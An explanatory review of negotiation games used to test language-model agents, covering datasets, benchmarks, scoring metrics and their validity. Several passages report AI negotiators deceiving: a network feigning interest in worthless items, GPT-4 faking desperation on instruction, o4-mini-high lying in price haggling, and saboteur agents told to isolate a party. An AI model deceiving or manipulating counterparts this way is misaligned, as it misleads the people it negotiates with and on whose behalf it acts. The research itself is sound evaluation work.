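# Negotiation Games as Tests of Language-Model Agents, and What They Show about Social Reasoning

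## What is a negotiation game, and why test language models with one?

A negotiation game is a simplified bargaining exercise in which two or more parties exchange messages and offers until they agree on terms or give up. Each party has private instructions about what to want, and a fixed rule converts the outcome into points. Teachers of negotiation have used these games since at least the 1980s. Researchers now run them with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model set to pursue a goal over many steps, as a negotiator must, is called an agent.

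Negotiation games interest researchers partly because people already hand tasks to language-model agents, and an agent that buys or sells for someone will sooner or later have to bargain. A good bargainer also has to work out what the other side wants, and researchers hope to use scores in bargaining games to measure whether a model can do this. Critics doubt that the scores show this, mainly because the games leave out so much.

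### The parts of a game

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a negotiation game in terms that fit most other games too. The setting names the parties and what they are negotiating, such as a landlord and a tenant working out a rental agreement. The issues are the terms still open, such as the monthly rent. Each party has a payoff table that lists the values a term can take, the points each value brings and the weight of each issue. An agent sees only its own table. A protocol sets who speaks when and which offers are allowed. An ending rule stops the game, in this case when both agents use a set phrase of agreement or after ten rounds.

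A party also needs to know what it gets if the talks fail. This is called its walk-away value, reservation value, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). In the games of Davidson and colleagues, both sides get zero if talks fail, so a party loses nothing by agreeing. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts its scenarios from negotiation courses for business students and gives each side a private walk-away value, so a bad deal can leave a party worse off than no deal.

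In most of these games, one side makes a complete proposal, which the other must accept or reject as a whole.

### A job offer with four possible deals

For example, a candidate and an employer might have two things left to settle. The salary can be high or low, and the job can come with three remote days a week or none. The candidate gets 40 points for the high salary and 60 for the remote days. The employer gets 70 for the low salary and 30 for no remote days. Neither gets points for any other term. The candidate has another offer and the employer has another applicant, each worth 25 points, so both get 25 if they fail to agree.

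| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Candidate's surplus | Employer's surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary, three remote days | 60 | 70 | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| High salary, no remote days | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| High salary, three remote days | 100 | 0 | 75 | −25 | 50 |
| Low salary, no remote days | 0 | 100 | −25 | 75 | 50 |

A party's surplus is the amount by which its utility from a deal, *u*, exceeds its walk-away value, *b*. Zhu and colleagues write this as *s* = *u* − *b* and use *P* for the joint surplus, which is the sum of the parties' surpluses. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to walking away. In this example, it contains low salary with remote days and high salary without them. The employer would turn down high salary with remote days because that deal leaves it 25 points worse off than hiring the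 other applicant. The candidate would turn down low salary without remote days because that deal is worse for the candidate than walking away.

The deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, does not distinguish between the two acceptable deals. Efficiency does, because it divides a deal's joint surplus by the largest joint surplus available (*P*/*P*\*). It is 80/80 for low salary with remote days and 20/80 for high salary without them. The surplus share, *s*/*P*, measures how the parties split the joint surplus. The candidate gets 35 of 80 points, about 44%, in the first deal and 15 of 20, or 75%, in the second. A candidate judged on surplus share alone would therefore seem to do much better in the second deal, even though it gets 20 fewer points.

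A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal is better for one party without being worse for another. High salary without remote days is off the frontier, because both sides gain by switching to low salary with remote days. The other three deals are on it, including the two that one side would refuse, so a deal can be on the frontier and still be unacceptable to one of the parties.

The good deal exists because the two sides value the issues differently. The candidate gives up 40 points on salary to keep 60 on remote work, and the employer gives up 30 points on remote work to keep 70 on salary. In single-issue bargaining, over salary alone, they would have nothing to trade, and one side could gain only what the other lost. Multi-issue bargaining allows such trades, and it can also include what Davidson and colleagues call compatible issues, where both sides want the same thing and only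 need to find that out. Their example is two people sharing a pizza who both like cheese.

Sometimes the zone is empty. If the candidate's other offer were worth 65 points, low salary with remote days would fall short at 60 and the only deal above 65 would give the employer nothing, so the right outcome would be no deal. Before their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a scenario of this type to screen for models that would reliably walk away.

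### From hats and balls to chatbots

Much of this work uses datasets that began with conversations between people. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) paid pairs of crowd workers to divide a handful of books, hats and balls, and collected 5,808 dialogues. Each worker had a hidden value for every item, with the whole pool worth 10 points, and every item was worth something to at least one of them. Both scored zero if they didn't reach a deal. The pairs agreed 80.1% of the time, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto optimal.

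The researchers then trained neural networks, far smaller than today's language models, on the transcripts. A network that only imitated human messages wrote fluently but gave in too easily. It averaged 4.7 points to its human partners' 5.8, counting failed talks as zero. The most aggressive version learned from the points it won and planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. It averaged 4.6 points to its human partners' 4.2, but it closed a deal in only 57.2% of its dialogues, compared with 76.5% for the imitator. The failed talks pulled its average slightly below the imitator's. In some dialogues, a trained network feigned interest in an item worth nothing to it so that it could concede the item later.

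He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, complained that people hardly bargain in such games. Most messages are bare offers, because hats and balls give players little to argue about. For their own dataset, CraigslistBargain, they took 1,402 real advertisements from the classified-ads site Craigslist and had crowd workers haggle over the prices in 6,682 dialogues. Messages were about twice as long as in the earlier dataset. People mentioned sick mothers and asked for extras, such as a couple of films with a DVD player. However, the utility function depended only on the final price. In one dialogue, a television listed at $275 sells for $225 after the seller agrees to deliver it, but the delivery adds nothing to the buyer's score.

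*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) seeks a compromise between rich conversation and easy scoring. Two players act as campsite neighbours and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player has a private ranking of the three goods, which makes a package worth 5, 4 or 3 points, and walking away earns 5 points. In one of the 1,030 dialogues, a keen runner who most wants water meets a neighbour who most wants food and likes a large fire. The runner gets all the water and one package of food, and the neighbour gets everything else. They score 19 and 22 points, which together is 31 more than they would have earned by walking away. The largest possible gain was 32.

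The same study recorded how satisfied people were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. Some participants scored poorly but were still satisfied because they thought the other person had good reasons for wanting the items. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a negotiation might still count as a success, although the payoffs alone would not show it.

By 2023 researchers were having chat models bargain, and their first difficulty was getting the models to follow the game. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had a seller and a buyer bargain over a balloon. Scripted opening lines set the seller's price at $20 and the buyer's at $10, and they measured success by the final price. They chose the game for its clear rules and measurable goal because they had found that models had more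 trouble following complicated rules. Some models still could not play it correctly. In May 2023 a model from Cohere refused $10 for the balloon and then named $8 as the lowest price it would accept.

Broader platforms soon followed, including NegotiationArena for games between two agents (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*) and a benchmark of "scoreable games" for several parties. Less than two years later, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) treated the findings from NegotiationArena as outdated because newer models reason so much better. Scores from those years may therefore be a poor guide to how later models negotiate.

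### Why testers turned to bargaining

The standard test of a language model is a fixed list of questions with known answers. Davidson and colleagues object that the questions may have leaked into a model's training text, and that models improve until the list is too easy to be useful. Negotiation avoids some of these problems because the result depends on what both sides do, so a model can't memorise the answers, and the test gets harder as the opponents get stronger. An experimenter can set a model against a copy of itself (self-play) or against a different model (cross-play), and can add issues to negotiate when the old games become easy.

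A negotiation also takes many turns, and the facts that matter most are hidden. The candidate in the job example does not know that the employer cares more about salary than about attendance. It has to ask, or infer this from the employer's offers, and the employer may have reasons to mislead it. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists four abilities that a successful negotiator needs: following the context, inferring the partner's motives, reasoning strategically and communicating well. One game can test all four, but a low score does not show which was missing.

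Negotiation games are also easy to score. As Bianchi and colleagues point out, the conversation can go almost anywhere and still end in a price or a split that a program can score across large numbers of games. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) instead has agents play characters with social goals in open-ended scenes, and evaluates several dimensions of their behaviour. This is closer to ordinary social life, but there is no table of points to determine how well a character did.

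### What the score is supposed to measure

Social reasoning here means inferring other people's aims, beliefs and likely responses, and acting on those inferences. A model can make the inferences without acting on them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make this distinction within theory of mind, the psychological term for the capacity to reason about other minds. They call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind.

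In their simple experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, it would have scored about 0.05 points a round less than perfect play. It actually scored 0.97 less, roughly the same as choosing at random. Mixtral 8x7B did better but still scored 0.54 points a round less than perfect play. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the gap between knowing and doing as a serious criticism of how researchers test theory of mind.

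A language model can earn points in a negotiation game without a partner model, meaning an estimate of what the other side wants, knows and will accept. This weakens the case for bargaining as a remedy, which is that points depend on how the model uses that estimate. Suppose the candidate in the job example ignores the employer and works down its own list. It first proposes high salary with remote days, worth 100 points to it, and then low salary with remote days, worth 60. An employer that accepts any deal worth more than 25 points to it refuses the first proposal and takes the second. They reach the most efficient deal available without either inferring anything about the other.

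This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where traits such as extraversion can't be observed directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Kearns points out that a model's score on a set of mathematics problems matters mainly as evidence of whether it can do mathematics, and the same reasoning applies to scores in negotiation games.

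Testers often infer an ability from a score without justifying the inference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence for construct validity. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real settings, is one component of construct validity. Davidson and colleagues claim that their games have it because people negotiate everywhere. That is a good reason to care about negotiation, but it doesn't establish that a game with one or two issues and a printed table of points resembles what people do.

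### When a simplification weakens a test

Real job negotiations have no payoff tables. A candidate may not know how much they value three days at home until the employer offers two, may suggest a six-month review that neither side had planned to discuss, and may have to work for years with the person they are negotiating with. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their games have only two parties and fixed payoffs, while real preferences are often ambiguous. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) makes a similar complaint about early studies built on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray, saying that more work is needed to get from that game to complex negotiations.

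Every test leaves things out, so a list of omissions does not settle much. A narrower version of the objection can be tested. A simplification weakens a negotiation test if it removes the need for an ability that real negotiation requires, and if restoring what was missing would change how models rank or behave.

Both conditions have to hold. Payoff tables meet the first, since an agent with a table never has to find out what the person it represents wants. But if the models that bargain best with tables also bargained best without them, and in much the same way, using tables would not distort comparisons between models. Meeting only the second condition is not enough either. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid structured output only 68.3% of the time without extra scaffolding, often because it added commentary to an otherwise correct answer. A more forgiving rule for reading answers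 could move such a model up a ranking, but we would learn nothing about its bargaining.

There is some reason to expect the second condition to hold at least some of the time. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people and language models with Bayesian agents, programs that update probabilities and optimise for the one game in front of them. The researchers acknowledge that two simplifications, fixed valuations and single-shot play, may have exaggerated the Bayesian agents' advantage. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini-high lied at a rate of 46.8% when only a price was at stake and 6.4% in games with several issues, according to language models acting as judges. They suspect that haggling over a price invites claims about costs or rival quotes that nobody can check. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the number of issues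 may not be the whole cause, but a tester who had run only the price game would have formed a very different opinion of the model.

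## How do two-party bargaining tests work?

Before the game starts, a tester chooses the number of issues, what each agent sees, how a program tells an offer from a passing remark, and what happens when an agent accepts terms it should have refused, among other things. NegotiationArena, the games of Davidson and colleagues, and a bilateral-trade environment from April 2026 differ on all of these points, which affects how far their results can be trusted.

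### Three games in NegotiationArena

Bianchi and colleagues set up three games for two agents. In the price game, the seller has one object that cost 40 ZUPs, an invented currency, and the buyer has 100 ZUPs to spend and values the object at 60. Each knows only its own figure. The seller names a price, and the two take turns for up to ten rounds. A sale at 45 gives the seller 5 points and the buyer 15.

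In the classic ultimatum game from experimental economics, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In NegotiationArena's version, the first player starts with $100 and both can make counteroffers for up to eight rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing.

In the resource game, one player starts with 25 Xs and 5 Ys and the other with 5 Xs and 25 Ys. Each player tries to maximise its total resources. The total counts an X and a Y equally, so one player can gain only what the other loses. GPT-4 often offered a trade such as 10 Xs for 3 Ys, which would lower its total by seven, and its messages to the other player gave diversification as the reason. A person with many apples and few oranges might make a similar offer, because people often value variety, but this game's scoring doesn't reward it.

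On every turn, an agent fills in a kind of form where it restates its name, resources and goal, writes out its reasoning, answers the last offer, adds a message and, if it wants, proposes a new trade. Agents restate these details because models sometimes invented resources they didn't have. A program passes the answer, message and trade to the other agent and hides the rest. The game ends when either agent accepts a trade or the rounds run out.

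The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 play one another. Each pair played 60 games in each order, and who went first mattered a great deal. In the resource game, GPT-4 won 76% of its decisive games against Claude 2.1 when it went second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it did. In the ultimatum game, the player who started with the money almost always came out ahead, unless that player was GPT-3.5. In the price game, most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4, the best buyer, paid 41 on average, which left the seller 1 of the 20 points available.

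Some of these scores reflect trouble with the rules more than poor bargaining. In a fifth of its price games, GPT-3.5 treated its production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get. In one ultimatum game it offered Claude 2.1 $30 in return for $10, and Claude 2.1 accepted even though it had no money. GPT-4 made a subtler mistake when it played a buyer who valued the object at about ten times its production cost. In 41% of trials it answered the seller's opening price with a *higher* one, compared with 11% when it played an ordinary buyer. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 took negotiating to mean meeting in the middle, even when the middle was above the asking price.

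The best-known result came from telling one GPT-4 agent to fake desperation and beg, while its opponent, also GPT-4, had the standard instructions. Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by about 20%. The researchers also told an agent to be cunning and insult its opponent. In the ultimatum game, the insulting agent got the larger share of the money in 82% of decisive games, which an ordinary second player almost never did. But its average payoff stayed at about $49, roughly what the ordinary player got, because more of its negotiations ended without a deal. The win rate excludes ties, including games in which both players get nothing, so it made a risky tactic look much better than it was.

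These experiments used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and the 20% figure is best read as history.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the hope that bargaining games can't be memorised. In the one-offer ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted almost any amount above zero, as game theory recommends, and its written reasoning sometimes named the game. The researchers then added one turn, so that the first player decided whether to accept an offer from the second. The final choice was still to take the offer or get nothing, but GPT-4 now became less likely to accept as the offers got less fair. It had probably learned the textbook answer to a famous game without being able to apply it to a slightly different one.

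### The same games with newer models

In December 2025, *The Illusion of Rationality* repeated the three games with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' results differed widely in the price game, where each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller. Their results should have become more alike if better reasoning led models towards one best way of playing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although its scores on general benchmarks are close to those of GPT-4.1. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. In the ultimatum game, it kept an average of $83.35 of the $100 when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini.

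The researchers also had models bargain with copies of themselves, widening the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation from 10 to 90. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the seller did better until the gap reached about 50, and the buyer did better after that. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the switch came at about 65. A ranking of sellers at one gap might therefore not hold at another, and NegotiationArena's main price game uses a single gap of 20.

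Both studies report anchoring, the tendency for a first number to pull later judgements towards it. Across 100 games of GPT-4 against itself, Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the seller's opening price and the final price, where 1 would mean the two always rose together. The newer study found 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures probably do not measure anchoring alone. A seller with high costs has reason both to open high and to refuse low offers, so the two prices would tend to rise together even if the buyer ignored the opening. *The Illusion of Rationality* also rescales both prices using the same two private values, which can by itself make them move together. A better test would fix both sides' values and have a script vary the opening price. The study's other finding about opening prices is easier to accept. Sellers with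 quite different costs often opened at 50 or another multiple of five, so they were not basing their opening prices on costs alone.

The newer study did not repeat the desperation experiment, and so does not tell us whether begging would still pay.

### Private notes and two kinds of agreement

In the games of Davidson and colleagues, each agent writes a private note every turn, listing the terms it would accept on each issue, and a public message to the other side. The agent sees its payoff table, all the public messages and a few of its own recent notes. Each model plays both sides and both speaking positions, and the researchers average the results to cancel out any advantage from a role or from speaking first.

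The notes let researchers check whether an agent's offers match its stated thinking. If an agent playing Alice writes that she needs at least five slices of pizza and then offers to take four, the researchers count that as a lapse. They also ask the agent to estimate how many slices Bob would accept, and count a lapse if it then offers him more. When GPT-4 played itself, it passed this second check 92% of the time. Google's chat-bison passed 61% of the time. An agent can pass this check even if its estimate is wrong.

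Two agents can both say the fixed phrase that ends a game while having different terms in mind, so Davidson and colleagues compare the terms in the agents' private notes. They count a "soft" agreement when those terms match, and a "hard" agreement when the terms match and both agents also use the phrase.

The ranking of models depends on whether soft or hard agreement is measured. In self-play, Claude 2 reached soft agreement in 61% of games and GPT-3.5 in 46%, but GPT-3.5 led on hard agreement, with 40% to Claude 2's 26%. GPT-4 was well behind both, at 28% soft and 19% hard. The study reports payoffs for soft agreements, so two agents could score points because their private notes matched, even if they had never declared a deal.

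The study reports payoffs, which run from 0 to 1, both with and without the games that ended in no agreement. The distinction matters most for GPT-4, which was much better than Claude 2 at finding the shared interest but reached agreement less often. On a single compatible issue, where both sides want the same thing, GPT-4 agreed in only 58% of games and earned 0.99 in those games, while Claude 2 agreed in 75% and earned 0.61.

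Games with room for cooperation were the hardest. When two issues matter differently to the two sides, as in the job offer with salary and remote days, both can earn more than 0.5 by trading one issue for the other. In the version with two contested issues, the five models that went on to play each other earned only 0.52 to 0.56 in their completed games. GPT-4 reached agreement in just 5% of its games. An agent can't see from its own table which trade would help the other side, so it has to find out, and then give something up before it knows what it will get in return. A second issue also made agreement less common for most models, whether or not there was anything to trade. Cohere's command was an exception, agreeing in 10% of games with one contested issue and in 35% to 40% of games with two.

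Slowness may explain some of this. GPT-4 averaged 9.58 rounds in self-play, with a limit of ten, and a pair still exploring trades at the limit scores the same as a pair that can't cooperate. The samples were also small, with a little over 15 runs on average for GPT-4 and at least 25 for the others.

When a model divides a fixed amount with a copy of itself, self-play also can't measure how well it bargains if researchers average over both roles, because the result is 0.5 for every completed game. Cross-play, which Zhu and colleagues also use in *PieArena*, can separate strong bargainers from weak ones. In cross-play over a single contested issue, GPT-3.5 took 0.61 of the payoff in completed games and GPT-4 took 0.46, even though GPT-4 was more capable by most other measures. Both models date from 2023. Meta's Llama 2 models, from the same year, failed the qualifying round, which required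 one agreement in ten attempts.

### Binding offers kept apart from talk

In open conversation, "I've seen these go for $80" could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. Scoring thousands of games automatically requires a way to tell these apart. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) separates offers from talk. Its agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands that the simulator carries out. An agent can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, wait, or quit. Messages can contain anything, but only offers and acceptances count towards a deal.

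The seller posts a list price, the buyer responds, and they alternate until one side accepts an offer or quits, or until ten rounds have passed. Each side can make up to three tool calls a turn and also writes reasoning that the other never sees.

Each side has a private reservation price, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will take. Both get zero if there is no deal. For example, if a seller would take $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $100, the surplus is $40. If they settle on $90, the seller gets $30 of the surplus, or 75%. The tests take their goods from Amazon price histories and the advertisements in CraigslistBargain.

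In many of the games, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so the zone of possible agreement is empty. Earlier tests had shown that models have trouble walking away. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the values in their price game, so that the seller wanted at least 60 and the buyer valued the object at 40, buyers still paid more than 40. Xia and colleagues (2024), cited by Bergemann and colleagues, found that an opponent's tactics could push models into irrational concessions in price bargaining.

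In the tournament, five models played both roles against each other and against themselves. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal was possible for 400 of the listings, and the table covers only those. Its last two columns multiply surplus share by deal rate, so failed talks count as zero.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Share × deal rate as buyer | Share × deal rate as seller |
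|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Every model did better as a seller than as a buyer, probably in part because the seller names the first price. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them. Despite these high opening prices, o3 closed 95.6% of its possible deals as a seller, compared with 98.0% as a buyer.

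As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly. It gave up 67% of its remaining room to concede in an average round, compared with 47% for o3, and finished its games soonest. It got the smallest share of the surplus, yet it also reached a deal least often, in 86.4% of games.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling as price discrimination, charging each buyer the most that buyer can be persuaded to pay. A very high opening price leaves room to come down by different amounts for different buyers. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% against a copy of itself. The better models were also more consistent across cheap and expensive goods. As a buyer, o3 took between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every price band, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 17% in the lowest band to 30% in the highest, where the surplus is usually larger and a mistake loses a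 smaller share of it.

This doesn't prove that opening high made o3 win, because the five models differ in many ways besides their opening prices. All five also had instructions to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed good advice. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better outcomes against other agents in MIT's international AI Negotiation Competition. Both findings could be right, since an agent can be warm while asking for three times its cost.

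In games where no price was acceptable to both sides, most models kept to their limits. GPT-4.1 was the worst seller, accepting a loss in 2.3% of these games on average across opponents. Against o3, it accepted a loss in 11.5% of games (23 of 200), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. As a seller, o3 never accepted a loss. GPT-4.1 would have looked almost perfectly safe if it had been tested against only one mild opponent.

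Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relays Yale University's December publicity for an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. This is probably the same tournament, since the counts match and Dirk Bergemann and Soheil Ghili both work at Yale, but the notice does not name the researchers, the paper or the models. If it is the same study, the "leading" models all date from 2025, and the results do not show which agent would drive the hardest bargain as of December 2026.

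### Training a model inside the game

Bergemann and colleagues also used the environment to train two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They first fine-tuned both to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. GPT-4.1 was the opponent in this second stage. For the final tests they added o3-mini, which neither stage had used.

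Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8B model raised its surplus share from 22.4% to 40.8% and its deal rate from 53.5% to 69.8%. Counting failed talks as zero, its share of the available surplus rose from about 12% to about 28%. The 14B model held out too much as a seller, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Sellers' shares after imitation were no higher than 68% in any price band, so this seller took at most about a third of the surplus over all its games, compared with 38% before any training.

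Reinforcement learning mostly undid this. The 14B seller again closed 99.0% of its possible deals, and its share of the surplus returned to 40.2%, about where it had started. The 8B buyer's share fell to 20.4%, slightly below its starting point.

The cause seems to lie in the reward, which was

*R* = 0.5 × *parsing* + 0.5 × *execution* + 0.5 × *consistency* + *surplus share*

The first two terms reward tool calls that the simulator can read and run. The third rewards an agent for not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already refused. The last term is zero whether an agent walks away from a bad deal or accepts it. Closing a deal can earn a reward and walking away never does, so training pushed the models towards closing. Where no acceptable price existed, the 8B seller accepted a loss against o3-mini in 4.0% of games before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement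 learning. The 14B seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so the reward did not do the same harm to both models.

The models' gains from imitation carried over to an unfamiliar opponent. Against o3-mini, the 8B buyer's share rose from 11.2% to 36.1% overall and from 1.8% to 31.5% in the lowest price band. That suggests the model had learned to scale its offers to the item's value rather than just memorising prices. Reinforcement learning removed most of this gain too, leaving the buyer's share at 11.6%. All of these tests used the same kind of price negotiation, so they do not show whether a model trained this way would do better when negotiating a job offer with several terms, or against a person. Bergemann and colleagues describe the training as a pilot study and suggest an explicit penalty for loss-making deals and a wider range of opponents.

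### What the designs leave out

In all three designs, the agents start with fixed aims and negotiate for a limited number of rounds, ending with a deal or no deal. None of the main experiments includes a human negotiator. The designs differ in what else they simplify.

| | NegotiationArena | Davidson and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is open to negotiation | One price, one sum of money, or two kinds of goods | One or two issues | One price |
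| What tells an agent its aims | Private values in the price game, a stated goal in the others | A private payoff table | A private reservation price |
| What counts as a deal | Either agent accepts a trade | Matching private notes, with or without a fixed phrase | Either agent accepts a binding offer |
| If talks fail | No gain for either side | Zero for both sides | Zero for both sides |
| Limit | Eight or ten rounds | Ten rounds | Ten rounds |

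Some of the simplifications are written into the instructions. The instructions for NegotiationArena's resource game rule out future rounds, so agents have no reason to protect a reputation. Davidson and colleagues tell agents to offer only values that appear in their payoff tables, so agents cannot propose terms the designers had not thought of. The bilateral-trade environment lets agents attach side offers to their prices, and its instructions encourage them to explore bonuses and bundles, but the score depends on the price alone, as it did in CraigslistBargain. A seller who adds a free helmet to get another $10 for a bicycle gains the full $10, with no deduction for the helmet.

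## How do negotiations among several parties get scored?

A two-party deal requires both parties to agree. With six parties, the rules must set how many have to agree and who can veto, and a deal can pass even though it leaves someone worse off. The best-known test of language models in this setting is based on the "scorable games" that Lawrence Susskind described in 1985 for teaching negotiation. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024), turned one of these exercises into a benchmark for language-model agents and added three new games.

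### Six parties and a sports complex

In one version of the base game, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, the city's governor, a workers' union, an environmental group and the neighbouring cities. The parties negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

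Each option is worth a private number of points to each party, up to a total of 100, and each party has a minimum score that it should insist on. Eventix needs at least 55 points. It can get up to 35 from the government grant, 23 from avoiding compensation to the neighbouring cities, 17 from hiring whom it likes, 14 from building offshore and 11 from doing as little as possible for the environment. The environmental group gets points only from the location and the environmental measures.

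Eventix opens by proposing its ideal deal. Over the next 24 rounds the agents speak one at a time, four turns each, in random order. The speaker sees the last six public messages and either supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. It also keeps private notes, where its instructions may tell it to guess what the others want or to plan its next move. In one transcript, GPT-4, playing Eventix, was considering a deal worth 58 points. It gave up some offshore building to please the ministry, saw that this lowered its score to 52, and cut the compensation to the neighbouring cities to raise the score to 57.

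After the last round Eventix names a final deal, and a program checks it. If *U*ᵢ(π) is what party *i* gets from deal π and τᵢ is its minimum, the deal passes when

*U*₁(π) ≥ τ₁, *U*₂(π) ≥ τ₂, and *U*ᵢ(π) < τᵢ for at most one party *i*

The company and the ministry, parties 1 and 2, each have a veto. For a deal to pass, at least three of the other four parties must also reach their minimum scores. Of the 720 possible deals, 55 pass, and 12 of those meet all six parties' minimums.

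If no deal passes, each party normally gets its minimum score, so that score is its walk-away value. The benchmark still counts a deal as a success if it leaves one party below that value. With the best instructions the researchers found, GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81% of its base games but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. In the other 48%, the deal passed but left someone worse off than no deal would have.

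Like a deal rate, the score ignores how good a passing deal is. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, found that this matters little in the base game, because most acceptable deals (62 of 77) are on the Pareto frontier, where no party can do better without another doing worse. The original count of acceptable deals was 55, and theirs differs because they corrected what they believed was a bug. In one of the other games, though, only 34 of 89 acceptable deals are on the frontier, so a passing deal there can leave much room for improvement.

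### How well GPT-4 did

A deal picked at random from the base game passes about 8% of the time. GPT-3.5 reached a passing deal 20% of the time and GPT-4 81%. Larger groups of GPT-4 agents agreed less often. Three agents reached a deal that satisfied everyone in 90% of games, four in 81%, five in 66% and six in 33%. The company's agent mattered most, since it alone writes the final deal. When GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played everyone else, the success rate dropped to 50%.

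Abdelnabi and colleagues believe that theory of mind helped. When they removed the instruction to infer the other parties' preferences, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 60%. When they asked each agent to guess every party's favourite option on every issue, GPT-4 was right 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 42% of the time.

However, the agents made these guesses before anyone had spoken, when they had only their own instructions and the public description of the project and the parties. Guessing that an environmental group will want to protect the seals takes some social knowledge, but it is different from learning what someone wants by negotiating with them.

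### Greedy parties and saboteurs

By default, every agent has instructions to compromise. In the greedy variant, one or more agents are told to get as many points as they can while still aiming for a deal. In the adversarial variant, one agent gets more than 100 points if the talks fail, which is more than any deal can give it. It is told to isolate another party by pushing deals that this party will oppose and the rest may support. The researchers either name the target or let the adversarial agent choose one. A deal in this variant must satisfy all five other parties to pass.

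Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these experiments with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal, with the original GPT-4 results for comparison.

| Who misbehaves | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
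| Nobody | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| The environmental group is greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| The company is greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two parties that gain from the project are greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| Everyone is greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| A saboteur chooses its victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| A saboteur has a named victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

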